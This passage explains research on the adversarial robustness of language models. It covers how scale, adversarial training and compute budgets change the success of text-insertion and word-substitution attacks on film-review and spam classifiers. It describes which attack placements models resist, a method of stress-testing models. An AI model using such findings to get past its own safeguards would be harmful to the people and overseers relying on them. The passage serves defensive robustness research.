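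Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that the benefit of scale also depends on the type of attack.

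Adversarial training was much more reliable and took surprisingly little compute. In one spam experiment, Howe and colleagues reduced an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%, using only 0.001% as much compute as pre-training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall, because each example takes more compute to process. A developer with a fixed compute budget for adversarial training would therefore get more robustness from a smaller model.

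At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, doubling the compute for both adversarial training and the attack made the attack more successful. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defence could eventually need less compute than attack. They are extrapolating from one kind of defence on models that are small by current standards.

Robustness in text also depends on how closely the attack resembles the one used in training. The larger models trained against text added at the end of the input also resisted text inserted slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted text at the beginning. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their film-review model. Training on examples from one word-substitution attack cut that attack's success rate from 22.7% to 16.9% but raised a second attack's from 84.1% to 86.8%, whereas SAM had made both less successful.
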